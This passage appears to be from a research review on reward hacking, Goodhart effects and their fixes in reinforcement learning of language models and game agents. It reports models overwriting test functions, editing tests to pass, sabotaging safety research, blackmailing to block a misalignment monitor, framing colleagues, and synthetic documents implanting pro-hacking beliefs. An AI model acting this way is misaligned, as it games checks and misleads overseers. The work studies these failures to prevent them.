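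| Extremal | The proxy's relationship to the goal changes at extreme values | A wind gauge that reads too low in storms beyond its design limit | Limit optimisation, or collect data at the extremes |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy doesn't affect the goal | A teacher who raises grades by altering them | Act on something that causes the goal |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Cobra breeders collecting a bounty | Keep the measure secret or hard to manipulate |

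The regressional and extremal variants call for opposite decisions about when to stop. Suppose a proxy equals the true value plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected gain in true value is then

true gain = proxy gain × V/(V + N)

where V is the variance of the true value and N is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real. True quality never falls, so stopping early only throws away improvement. *Embedded Agency* (2019), whose example the basketball players are, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because the developer can estimate the true value with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on noisy evidence.

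Gao and colleagues use this result to interpret their curves. Such noise can't make true quality fall, so something else must have caused the decline. They attribute it mainly to the extremal variant. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In that case, stopping early does make sense, and so does labelling some very long answers.

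They didn't expect the adversarial variant in their experiment, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. The invented usage policies that Liu and colleagues found come closer, although training could produce such a trick in a model with no aim of its own. The adversarial category is hard to apply because it depends on what an agent wants as well as on statistics. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one doesn't describe what Goodhart's original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the variants often occur together, so one system may need several remedies.

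### Why a KL penalty can fail

Even when limiting optimisation is the right idea, a particular limit may not work. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the error in the proxy reward (the proxy reward minus the true value) is heavy-tailed. This means that extreme errors are rare but much more common than in a normal or exponential distribution.

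To see why, suppose a model usually behaves normally but occasionally gives an answer whose reward is too high by a very large error, t. If it does this with probability 10/t, its average reward rises by about 10 however large t is. Its KL divergence from the starting model depends on how rarely the starting model gives such answers. The table compares a heavy tail, where the starting model's chance of an error of at least t is 1/t², with a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

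| Error t | Share of answers with the error | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the reward error has a light tail, a given increase in reward always incurs about the same penalty. If the tail is heavy, the model can make the penalty arbitrarily small by exploiting a larger and rarer error. Its reward is then high, but its average true quality stays about the same as the starting model's because its other answers are about as good as before.

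In this case, optimisation is useless rather than harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the tail of the error distribution also affects which form applies.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without bound. A developer in that situation should optimise harder. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest using a bounded or light-tailed reward. This changes the objective, but capping a score is a much smaller change than rewriting it.

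They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, scoring 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model in one test and 30,000 random strings in another. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings also found none with enough reward to justify the KL divergence needed to exploit it. Using the best one 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. This failure therefore probably did not affect those models, although later rewards could have heavier tails.

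The theorem proves that a bad policy with a high reward and a low penalty exists, but training may never find it. The more hopeful result for light tails assumes that errors are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate that assumption.

Penalties other than KL may work better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Under a KL penalty, true reward rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. Under higher-order Rényi penalties, which more heavily penalise large increases in the probability of rare answers, true reward tracked the proxy more closely. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a related proof that a chi-squared penalty can give guarantees that a KL penalty can't.

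In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared penalty is roughly the new probability squared, divided by the old one. That gives (10/t)² ÷ (1/t²) = 100 whatever the size of the error, so choosing rarer errors doesn't reduce the penalty. But with an even heavier tail, this penalty would also shrink to zero as t grows. If the chance of an error of at least t were 1/t^1.5, the penalty would be about 100/√t.

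The model that the penalty compares against also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested reference resets, in which developers periodically replace that model with the current version of the model being trained. Resets worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the model near the good region it has just found. If so, a penalty can do more than determine when optimisation stops.

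### Combining several reward models

An ensemble of reward models limits the damage from any one model's mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement. If four models give an answer 3 and one gives it 9, the average is 4.2, so a language model can still raise its reward by exploiting one reward model's error. The lowest score is 3, so exploiting that error doesn't raise the reward.

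None of these methods helps if all five models give the answer 9 for the same bad reason. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and that they worked better when their members were pre-trained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar errors.

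*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, the result approaches what training on the average reward would produce, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones, so quadrupling the size of an ensemble halves only the part of the problem that comes from disagreement between members.

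If raters prefer confident answers, every reward model trained on their labels will tend to prefer them too. An ensemble of those models can't remove this shared error, as we would expect if specification failures and proxy gaming need different fixes. But reward models built on the same pre-trained network can also share mistakes that were never in the labels, and an ensemble can't remove those either. Whether the models share an error is therefore a better guide to whether an ensemble will help than whether the error counts as a specification failure or as proxy gaming.

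### Better graders and better rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the two failures side by side. The researchers trained language models on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second AI model, the grader, checked each answer against its rubric. Training could go wrong if the grader credited criteria the answer had not met, or if the rubric left out something important.

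The researchers detected grader errors with a panel of three stronger AI models that applied the same rubrics. To detect gaps in the rubrics, they asked strong judges to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's without a rubric. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak grader and once with a strong one.

| Measure | Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|
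| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) | Medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| | Science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The strong grader removed most of the grader errors, but the trained models were still worse overall than the originals. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and about 9% to checking facts or penalising unwanted content.

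Models trained with the weak grader were affected by both the grader's errors and the incomplete rubric, so the smaller fall in quality with the strong grader may have come entirely from removing the grader's errors. It therefore doesn't show that better grading fixes an incomplete rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal based on how closely a model's ordinary answers resemble the ones it gives when shown the rubric. With the weak grader, this signal peaked in the middle of training, close to where the panel's score did, so developers could have used it for early stopping. With the strong grader, it kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The signal could therefore help detect grader errors, but it did not reveal the gaps in the rubric.

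This fits the prediction that limiting optimisation suits a proxy with exploitable errors and that an incomplete objective needs a rewrite. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the most important condition, rewriting the rubrics, and they had only one training run for each combination of subject and grader. They name adding negative criteria and changing the weights as next steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training begins and describes this as complementary to fixes applied during training.

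### How close the false reward is

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) compares staying near a safe policy with a different kind of fix. In this fix, the agent first learns from experience that contains no reward hacking. When the agent later receives a surprising reward, the method trains two temporary copies of it, one that learns from the new experience and one that doesn't, and scores both by the agent's current estimate of what is valuable. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other.

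In one small game, the agent should push a box upwards, but a tile elsewhere gives a false reward of 5. An agent that learns from the tile starts to neglect the box. This lowers its score under the old values, so the method discards the experience. Across seven simulated tasks, each run ten times, agents using this method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents hacked the reward. On the robot-control tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

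The researchers then asked whether a penalty for moving away from the safe policy could have worked in the four grid games. They calculated whether any strength of penalty would rank the intended policy above both the safe policy and the hacking one, but didn't train agents with the penalty. A suitable strength existed in 40% to 100% of runs in one game, depending on how they measured distance and chose actions, and in no runs in another.

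A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the safe policy earns a reward of 10, the intended policy earns 20 at a distance of 4 from the safe policy, and hacking earns a false reward of 50 at a distance of 6. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the intended policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2.5, and it beats hacking only if λ is above 15. No λ meets both conditions. If hacking earned the same 50 at a distance of 30, any λ between about 1.2 and 2.5 would work.

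A KL penalty fails for the same reason when reward errors are heavy-tailed, because the model can get a large false reward while barely changing from its starting point. The amount of false reward that a small change can produce is therefore a better guide to whether a penalty will work than the name "proxy gaming", which covers both versions of the example.

The name "specification failure" is a better guide to the fix. Opryshko and colleagues say their method would not help with the boat that circled to collect bonuses. If the agent has already learned to value the bonuses, circling scores well under its current values and the method allows it. They recommend better reward design here, including bonuses that cancel out around a loop. Their claim rests on an argument rather than an experiment, but it agrees with the formula for best-of-n sampling, in which limiting optimisation never produces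 a gain when α is zero or negative.

So the two names are enough to tell whether limiting optimisation can produce any gain at all, but not whether or how to limit it. Within proxy gaming, the fix is more optimisation when the error is independent light-tailed noise, an ensemble when errors differ between reward models, and a cap or a repair when there is a large false reward close to the starting model. The shape of the error is therefore a more useful guide than the name, though none of these experiments tested both a rewritten objective and a limit on optimisation on both failures.

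Developers can learn something about that shape before they commit to a training run. The tail tests by Kwa and colleagues took about 13 hours on a single graphics processor. Best-of-n sampling doesn't require training the language model, and Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy and true scores was similar under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore ask people to rate the answers with the highest proxy scores out of 10, 100 and 1,000 samples, and see whether quality falls as the number of samples grows.

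## Inner and outer misalignment: changing the reward or changing what is learned

If the names "outer" and "inner" misalignment are a good guide to the fix, changing the reward should work best for outer failures, and changing how the model generalises should work best for inner ones.

Here a failure counts as outer if some of the feedback in training was bad, and inner if all of it was good.

### Moving the coin

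The clearest inner failure is the CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been in training. To find out how much variety would prevent this, Langosco and colleagues kept the reward function the same and trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of training levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin in the test levels, and larger shares helped more.

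Such a small share can work because in the other 98% of levels, running to the end and fetching the coin earn the same 10 points, so training doesn't favour either goal. In the remaining 2%, an agent that ignores the coin usually earns nothing.

Shah and colleagues replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was.

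Changing the reward alone should achieve nothing, for the same reason as in the maze with the yellow lines, but none of these experiments changed the reward to test this.

The fix still depends on the reward, because moving the coin helps only if the agent then earns different amounts for the two goals. *CoinRun* tested whether an agent could manage without this information about rewards. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, only slightly more often than a script that chose randomly among rightward moves and jumps (55.50%). Another agent, trained with a method called ACE, kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there. It turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. So for some training methods, seeing new situations may be enough.

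### Searching for the levels that separate two goals

Designers often won't know which rare situations separate the goal they intended from an accidental one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way of training that looks for those situations automatically. It uses a quantity called regret:

Regret = best possible reward in a level − reward the agent gets

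Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the agent's largest regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward. Another part of the training program, called the adversary, repeatedly selects levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those.

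Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner averages at least 0.99, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce that mouse. But an adversary would choose the other 1% of mazes, where the mouse's regret is up to 1, so the mouse can keep its regret low in every maze only by looking for the cheese.

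The researchers prove both parts of this claim. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as good enough if the share of levels that separate the goals is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within the same margin of the lowest possible will earn close to the maximum reward on any mixture of levels, including the one it encounters in deployment.

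They then trained agents in three small maze games, varying the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. Agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method was still reliable at 1%. The best method, which could also edit levels to make new ones, was reliable in all three games at every share above zero.

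That method used a separate program to calculate the best possible score for each level, which real developers would not have. When the method had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in a game where the agent collects keys and opens chests. Agents rarely reached a high score in the levels that mattered, so the method probably underestimated their regret there. The regret-based methods also failed when no training level separated the goals, unless the edits could create one that did.

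Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such cases. If so, the adversary would presumably select the levels where the reward was wrong and train the agent more on the mistake. This fix for inner misalignment therefore works only if there is no outer misalignment in the levels the adversary selects.

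### Closing a coding loophole

The best comparison of fixes for an outer failure is *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark built around a loophole in a programming task. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on medium and hard problems from the LeetCode website. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its answer. The model could define its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one and could pass any code.

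Before training, the model tried this in about one in 1,100 answers. It found the loophole in every unprotected run, usually within 80 to 100 training steps. After training, it hacked 79% of the test problems, and in another 14% it replaced the checking function even though its answer was correct. The test problems used other names for the function, so the model had not simply memorised a name.

The researchers combined several monitors, which flag suspected hacks, with two ways of handling flagged answers. A penalty subtracts as much reward as a correct answer earns. Screening leaves the flagged answer out of the update, so the model learns nothing from it. Screening counts as a reward-side fix here because it stops hacks from being rewarded, though it could also be seen as a change to the data. The researchers ran each condition three times.

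| Fix | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Loophole closed | About 0% |
| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% |
| Screening, perfect monitor | 0.9% |
| Penalty, monitor right 90% of the time | 15% on average, with one run learning to hack |
| Penalty, probe reading the model's activations | 0% |
| Screening, the same probe | One run learned to hack |
| Screening, another AI model as judge | Two runs learned to hack |
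| Inoculation prompting | From low to almost complete, depending on the run |

With a perfect monitor, either method also made the model better at programming than training without the loophole did. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that hacking may go along with poor reasoning in general.

Some hacking remained after screening, even though the model never learned from a successful hack. It still learned from correct answers that also replaced the checking function. That habit grew during training, and some hacking grew with it.

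Less accurate monitors often prevented hacking too, but they also impaired learning. The AI judge caught 85–95% of the hacks but was right only about half the time during training, mostly because it flagged honest answers. Penalizing the answers it flagged still protected against hacking, but the model learned much less about programming. Penalties generally prevented hacking better than screening did, though screening did slightly less damage to programming ability.

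A simple calculation shows how a penalty can fail. Let a correct answer earn 1, let P be the penalty, and let q be the share of hacks that the monitor catches. Ignoring a small reward for formatting,

average reward for a hack = 1 − qP

With a penalty of 1 and a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns an average reward of 0.1. If the model can honestly solve only 5% of the problems, hacking earns twice as much reward as attempting them honestly. Raising the penalty to 1.2 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.08. The researchers saw a failure of this kind in one run with the 90% monitor, where undetected hacks earned enough reward to outweigh the penalties.

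Three runs are very few here, because most runs either had almost no hacking or reached a hacking rate of 40–60%. Even if none of three runs learns to hack, the true risk could still be as high as 63% per run. The comparison with unprotected training is somewhat stronger evidence. If a penalty made no difference and three of six runs happened to learn hacking, all three would be the unprotected ones one time in twenty. The benchmark's own significance tests appear stronger, but they compare averages problem by problem, so they mostly reflect the number of problems rather than the number of runs.

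The last row of the table, inoculation prompting, matters most for the crossover because it leaves the reward unchanged. During training, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the model to exploit loopholes or to care only about passing the tests, and they removed the prompt afterwards. This gave modest protection on average, but some runs learned to hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also harmed programming ability the most. In this set-up, the reward-side fix clearly did better, as one would expect from the name "outer misalignment".

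### How inoculation prompting works

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the instructions to match flawed feedback, whereas the usual approach is to change the feedback to match the task. If the training examples contain code that only passes the visible test, the prompt asks for such code, even though the aim is to prevent it. The model can then learn to write such code when asked, and need not learn to write it in general.

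In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model picked up both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When each training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered in English once that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead produced answers in Spanish without capitals.

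The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. Training usually minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the response it should have produced. Suppose the choice of language is a single prediction, and the model gives Spanish a probability of 0.001 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after the instruction. The loss is then 6.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Because the loss with the instruction is so small, training hardly changes the model's general tendency to speak Spanish. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising and the model still learns to use them.

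To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model "You are Bob" then inoculated it against Spanish, even though the sentence contains no mention of language. The Alice version had a much weaker effect, and the researchers don't know why.

Wichers and colleagues found related evidence in four of the five cases they checked. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case is a problem for the theory because none of the prompts made Qwen 2, a base model not trained to follow instructions, hack at all, yet they still protected it. The prompts may have made hacking more likely by too little to show up in the samples, or surprise may be only part of the explanation.

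Their experiments are also relevant to the crossover, though the paper doesn't discuss this. In two of the four settings, the training examples themselves were bad, containing either hacked code or rude replies to Reddit posts. These settings resemble outer failures. In the other two, each example was correct on its own. One used restaurant reviews with accurate ratings, selected so that reviews mentioning ambiance were always positive. The other used maths questions in which the user always proposed the right answer, so agreeing was always right. Models trained on these examples learned to rate by ambiance and to agree with users who were wrong, which is close to goal misgeneralisation.

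Inoculation helped in all four settings. With the restaurant reviews, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Inoculation also reduced agreement with wrong users, although the prompt to "Respond as if" the solution is correct was far less effective than the prompt to "Behave as if" it is. So a generalisation-side fix can help with both kinds of failure. A crossover is still possible, because a reward-side fix might do better on the outer failures.

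The protection seemed to weaken with longer training in two of the settings, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models can still misbehave under some harmless-looking system prompts. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), inoculation cuts the link between flawed feedback and the model's behaviour in ordinary use. The paper proposes keeping that link and labelling the training examples by the kind of evaluation they received, so that the model can still learn something useful from weak feedback. Its evidence so far comes from two small experiments.

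### Swapping the prompt after the answer

Recontextualization, a method described in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (ICML 2026), extends this idea to reinforcement learning. First the model answers a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, such as one telling it not to tailor its code to the tests. The developers score the answer with the usual flawed reward. Before updating the weights, they replace the prompt with one that permits misbehaviour, so the model learns as though it had been answering that prompt.

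If the model writes honest code and gets a high reward, it learns to write honest code even when it has permission to cheat. If it cheats and gets a high reward, it learns to cheat when it has permission, which is less harmful than learning to cheat unprompted. The reward is as exploitable as before, but the model learns something different from it.

The paper reports less specification gaming in four settings: chat answers scored by a crude criterion, code with incorrect tests, code that can overwrite its evaluation function, and training that rewards sycophancy. The third has the same kind of loophole as the Qwen3-4B benchmark. In early experiments in the chat setting, averaged over five runs, using the same prompt for answering and training made gaming worse, whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged exploits. To reduce gaming, the training prompt had to be more permissive than the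 answering prompt. A vague instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one naming the exact cheat, so developers may not have to predict which loophole a model will find.

Recontextualization made models somewhat worse at following instructions. In an early version of the sycophancy experiment, a model scored 60.1 on a test of obeying precise instructions before reinforcement learning, 57.6 after ordinary training and about 55.5 after training with recontextualization. The larger drop is not very surprising, because recontextualization often trains a model on answers that don't do what the prompt asked.

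In another early experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that missed 30% of lies, and recontextualization reduced deception. But they later found that a detail of their training algorithm was causing many answers to drop out of the updates, and that irrelevant prompts worked about as well. With a better detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for recontextualization. That gap could easily be chance, but the result gives no reason to add recontextualization once the reward is good.

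The method's developers say that knowing about a flaw in the reward is often much easier than removing it. Human raters like flattery, for example, and there is no obvious way to collect ratings that don't reflect this. So changing the reward may not be possible, even when it would be the ideal fix for an outer failure.

### Learning to hack from honest answers

Reversing the same method can create a reward hacker. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect test each and a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. The model hacked 28% of the time. They discarded every hack, checked the remaining answers by hand, and trained the model on those answers with the system prompt removed. The trained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of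 the same kind.

They also trained models with the prompt left in, and on hacked answers. Together these runs form a small four-cell experiment of their own:

| Training answers | Hacking prompt kept in training | Hacking prompt removed |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Hacking fell | Hacking rose |
| All hacked | Hacking rose | Hacking rose most |

A perfect reward for outcomes would remove the hacked answers, and keeping the prompt is a form of inoculation. Each alone reduced the damage, but only doing both made the model hack less than it had at the start.

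The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the written reasoning mentioned the tests, about a third included a stated intention to pass them, and a fifth included a remark that one was wrong. The training therefore rewarded thinking about how to pass the tests, even though the final code was honest. Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a tendency to copies of itself through hidden patterns in its output. To check, ariana_azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so hidden patterns can't explain the whole effect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less after training whether the prompt was removed or kept.

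The post notes that, in the table's two middle results, training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacked answers with it. One commenter objected that the models trained on hacked answers had been told to hack, which would itself limit what they learned. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the main finding that hacking rose above the original model's level. A more serious gap is that the researchers didn't train a model on the honest answers with the reasoning removed. If hacking still rose in that model, the reasoning could not be the cause.

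This failure is inner misalignment by the definition used here, because every rewarded outcome was good. It would be outer misalignment if the definition also required good feedback to reward good reasons. It differs from ordinary goal misgeneralisation because the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. Under either name, a developer could change the prompts or start judging the reasoning, though judging the reasoning risks teaching models to hide it.

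### Removing 1.2% of the examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared several fixes in a game where a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

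Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning on this reward, only two learned to hack. The others got better at the game. In a second experiment, the researchers first trained models that had not hacked on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of those examples contained hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. After the same reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked in 96% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all, even after training on the examples. The flaw in the reward was the same every time, so it can't by itself explain which models hacked.

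Khalifa and colleagues tried their fixes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them brought hacking below 20%, but they had very different effects on the real task:

| Fix | Effect on solving the real problem |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions not to touch the test | Fell to zero |
| Milder instructions | Settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for hacking | Recovered and kept improving |
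| Hacks removed from the worked examples | Reached about 78%, the best result |

Inoculation nearly eliminated hacking once the prompt was removed. Judged only by the hacking rate, both inoculation and the strict instructions would have looked successful.

The penalties worked even though a hack still earned some reward. A failed attempt earned 0, an honest solution earned 1, and a hack earned 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Trying honestly therefore has a higher expected reward than hacking only when the model's chance of success is above 1 − p. This threshold is 75% at the smallest penalty and 25% at the largest, which fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed hacking better. The effect also carried over to other programming tasks, with the hacking rate on the HumanEval benchmark falling from 38% to as little as 15%.

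The last row of the table is the most surprising for the crossover. Removing the hacked examples did not change the reward used in reinforcement learning, under which any hack would still have earned full reward, but the model didn't look for one. Deleting bad examples does correct bad feedback in the first stage of training. But the loophole was in the second stage, and changing the earlier data worked better than a penalty aimed directly at the loophole.

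This fix would not have helped in the Qwen3-4B benchmark, where the model found the loophole without any tainted examples. It also requires someone to check every example against the true goal once, before reinforcement learning begins. The penalty instead needs a detector that runs throughout training. In this game the detector is simple, because every hack changes a file that an honest solution would leave alone.

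### How far the crossover holds

In the two outer failures where researchers compared a penalty with inoculation prompting, the penalty was the better choice. In the coin and cheese examples, training on more varied levels worked, and the reward had no error to fix. These results fit the prediction that outer failures need a change to the reward and inner failures need a change to what is learned. That prediction is probably right for clear cases.

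This crossover has not yet been demonstrated. The evidence for inner failures comes mostly from small agents in games, while the evidence for outer failures comes mostly from language models writing code. The claim about changing the coin agent's reward rests on an argument rather than an experiment. The outer result also depends on which generalisation-side fix is compared, since a penalty worked better than inoculation in *Countdown-Code* but did worse than cleaner examples. A better test would use two versions of one programming environment, one with an exploitable checker and the other with a sound checker but misleadingly uniform problems, and try both a penalty and more varied problems on each version.

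It may be more practical to ask whether the bad behaviour already appears during training than whether the misalignment is inner or outer. Qwen3-4B overwrote its tests where a monitor could see it, so developers could penalise the behaviour. The coin agent did nothing wrong in training, so there was nothing to penalise. In GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, the warning signs were in the reasoning but not in the code. A developer can check for all this before choosing a fix, without deciding whose definition of inner misalignment is correct.

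| Failure | Reward-side fix | Generalisation-side fix | Both tried in one set-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner: coin agent | Nothing to correct, by argument only | Large improvement from random coins in 2% of levels | No |
| Inner: maze games | Nothing to correct, by argument only | Regret-based training usually beat ordinary training | No |
| Inner, though disputed: honest answers from GPT-4o-mini | Hacking rose despite perfect outcome labels | Hacking fell when the prompt was also kept | Yes |
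| Outer: Qwen3-4B loophole | About 0% hacking with a perfect penalty, 0.9% with screening | Modest and variable protection from inoculation | Yes, three runs each |
| Outer: *Countdown-Code* | Penalties cut hacking and preserved real performance | Inoculation cut hacking at a cost; clean examples did best of all | Yes |
| Outer: recontextualization settings | Ordinary training did about as well once the lie detector was good | Less gaming with the flawed reward unchanged | Only in the lie-detector experiment |

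## When a flaw in the reward leads to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also misbehave in situations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow fault. According to *Conditional misalignment*, Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had trained to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Later that year, Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have the same effect. Models that exploited loopholes in its coding tasks also tried to sabotage safety research.

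The cheating is an outer failure, because a loophole rewards it. The wider misbehaviour looks like an inner failure, because no reward ever encouraged the model to do things like frame a colleague for fraud. Under the definition used for the coin and coding experiments, both would count as outer failures because some of the feedback was bad, which would suggest changing the reward. Labelling them separately suggests changing the reward to address the cheating, and changing how the model generalises from cheating to address the wider misbehaviour.

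Two groups have tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models, and they disagree about whether the generalisation-side fix works.

### Three fixes on one model

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The system prompt described how to cheat, either by ending the program before the tests ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Training took only 24 steps. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was doing so nearly all the time by the end.

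The researchers then used three evaluations to look for wider misbehaviour. In Petri, another AI model puts the trained model through 101 scenarios, and a judge scores eight kinds of bad behaviour. In Monitor Disruption, the model learns that a system for detecting misalignment is about to be switched on, and has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant that will gain influence if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can invent the violation. The overall score is the average of ten numbers, eight of them from Petri.

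The researchers compared three fixes. The first was to patch the environment so that neither hack worked. The second was inoculation prompting, which left the loopholes open but told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The third was to train the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents, written by another AI model, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. One of these documents was a magazine article dated 2035 about how developers came to value hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. If the third fix had worked, developers could have used it to protect a model against later training that they did not control.

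Each condition without the documents had five runs, and each condition with them had four. Ordinary reward hackers scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models still hacked, but their scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Training in the patched environment also kept wider misbehaviour low. The models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to hack, and on average they did worse than ordinary hackers on all ten components.

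Judging by its responses, the documents had nevertheless convinced the model. Jose and Stastny adapted most of their tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which found that such documents often, but not always, implant genuine beliefs. The document-trained model defended reward hacking in answers to direct questions, in practical tasks and in a debate with another model. It also judged examples of hacking from the training runs more favourably than the original Llama did.

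The paper reports p = 0.008 for the difference between hackers trained with and without the documents. The four document-trained runs had the four highest scores of the nine. If the documents made no difference, the chance of this would be 1/126, or 0.008, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine. That is the smallest p-value possible with groups of four and five, so it shows that the two sets of scores don't overlap, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are. The paper calls the test two-sided, which would usually double the one-sided probability of 1/126. It may not double when the groups differ in size, because giving the document group the four lowest scores can produce a smaller gap than the one observed.

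### What the documents did before any hacking

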